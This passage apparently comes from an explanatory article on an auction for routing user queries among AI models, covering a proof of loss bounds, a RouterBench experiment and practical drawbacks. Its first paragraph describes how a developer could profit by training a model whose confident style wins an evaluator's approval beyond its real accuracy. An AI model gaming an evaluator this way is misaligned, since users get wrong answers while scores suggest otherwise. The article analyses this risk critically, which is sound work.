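A more serious limitation is that sellers have to be honest about what the evaluator will accept, which may differ from what is correct. Suppose the evaluator accepts 85% of B's answers because of their confident style, although only 70% are right. B's honest score is now $0.083, so it beats A and makes a profit. Neither seller has lied, but the user gets the right answer 70% of the time instead of 90%. A developer in this auction would profit from training a model to win the evaluator's approval,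 as El and Zou trained theirs to win an audience's.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average loss from such mistakes is at most proportional to the combined size of the evaluator's errors and the sellers' errors in predicting the evaluator. They also identify conditions under which the buyer doesn't lose money on average. One is that the evaluator accepts the winner's answers no more often than they are correct.

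The experiment used RouterBench, with its 11 older models. No companies took part; a small neural network stood in for each seller and predicted whether its model would answer correctly, so the experiment did not test whether real sellers would bid honestly. The auction beat five other routers on all six sets of questions, by 3 points on a programming test but by only 0.03 points on HellaSwag. It improved further when the simulated sellers could look up how their models had done on similar questions.

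Such an auction would also have to show every query to every bidder, including the sellers that lose, which would conflict with many customers' data rules. Sellers would need to keep a deposit too, because a rejected answer can leave them owing money. Under ordinary per-token pricing, a developer gains traffic when a router overestimates its model, and still gets paid when the answers are wrong.
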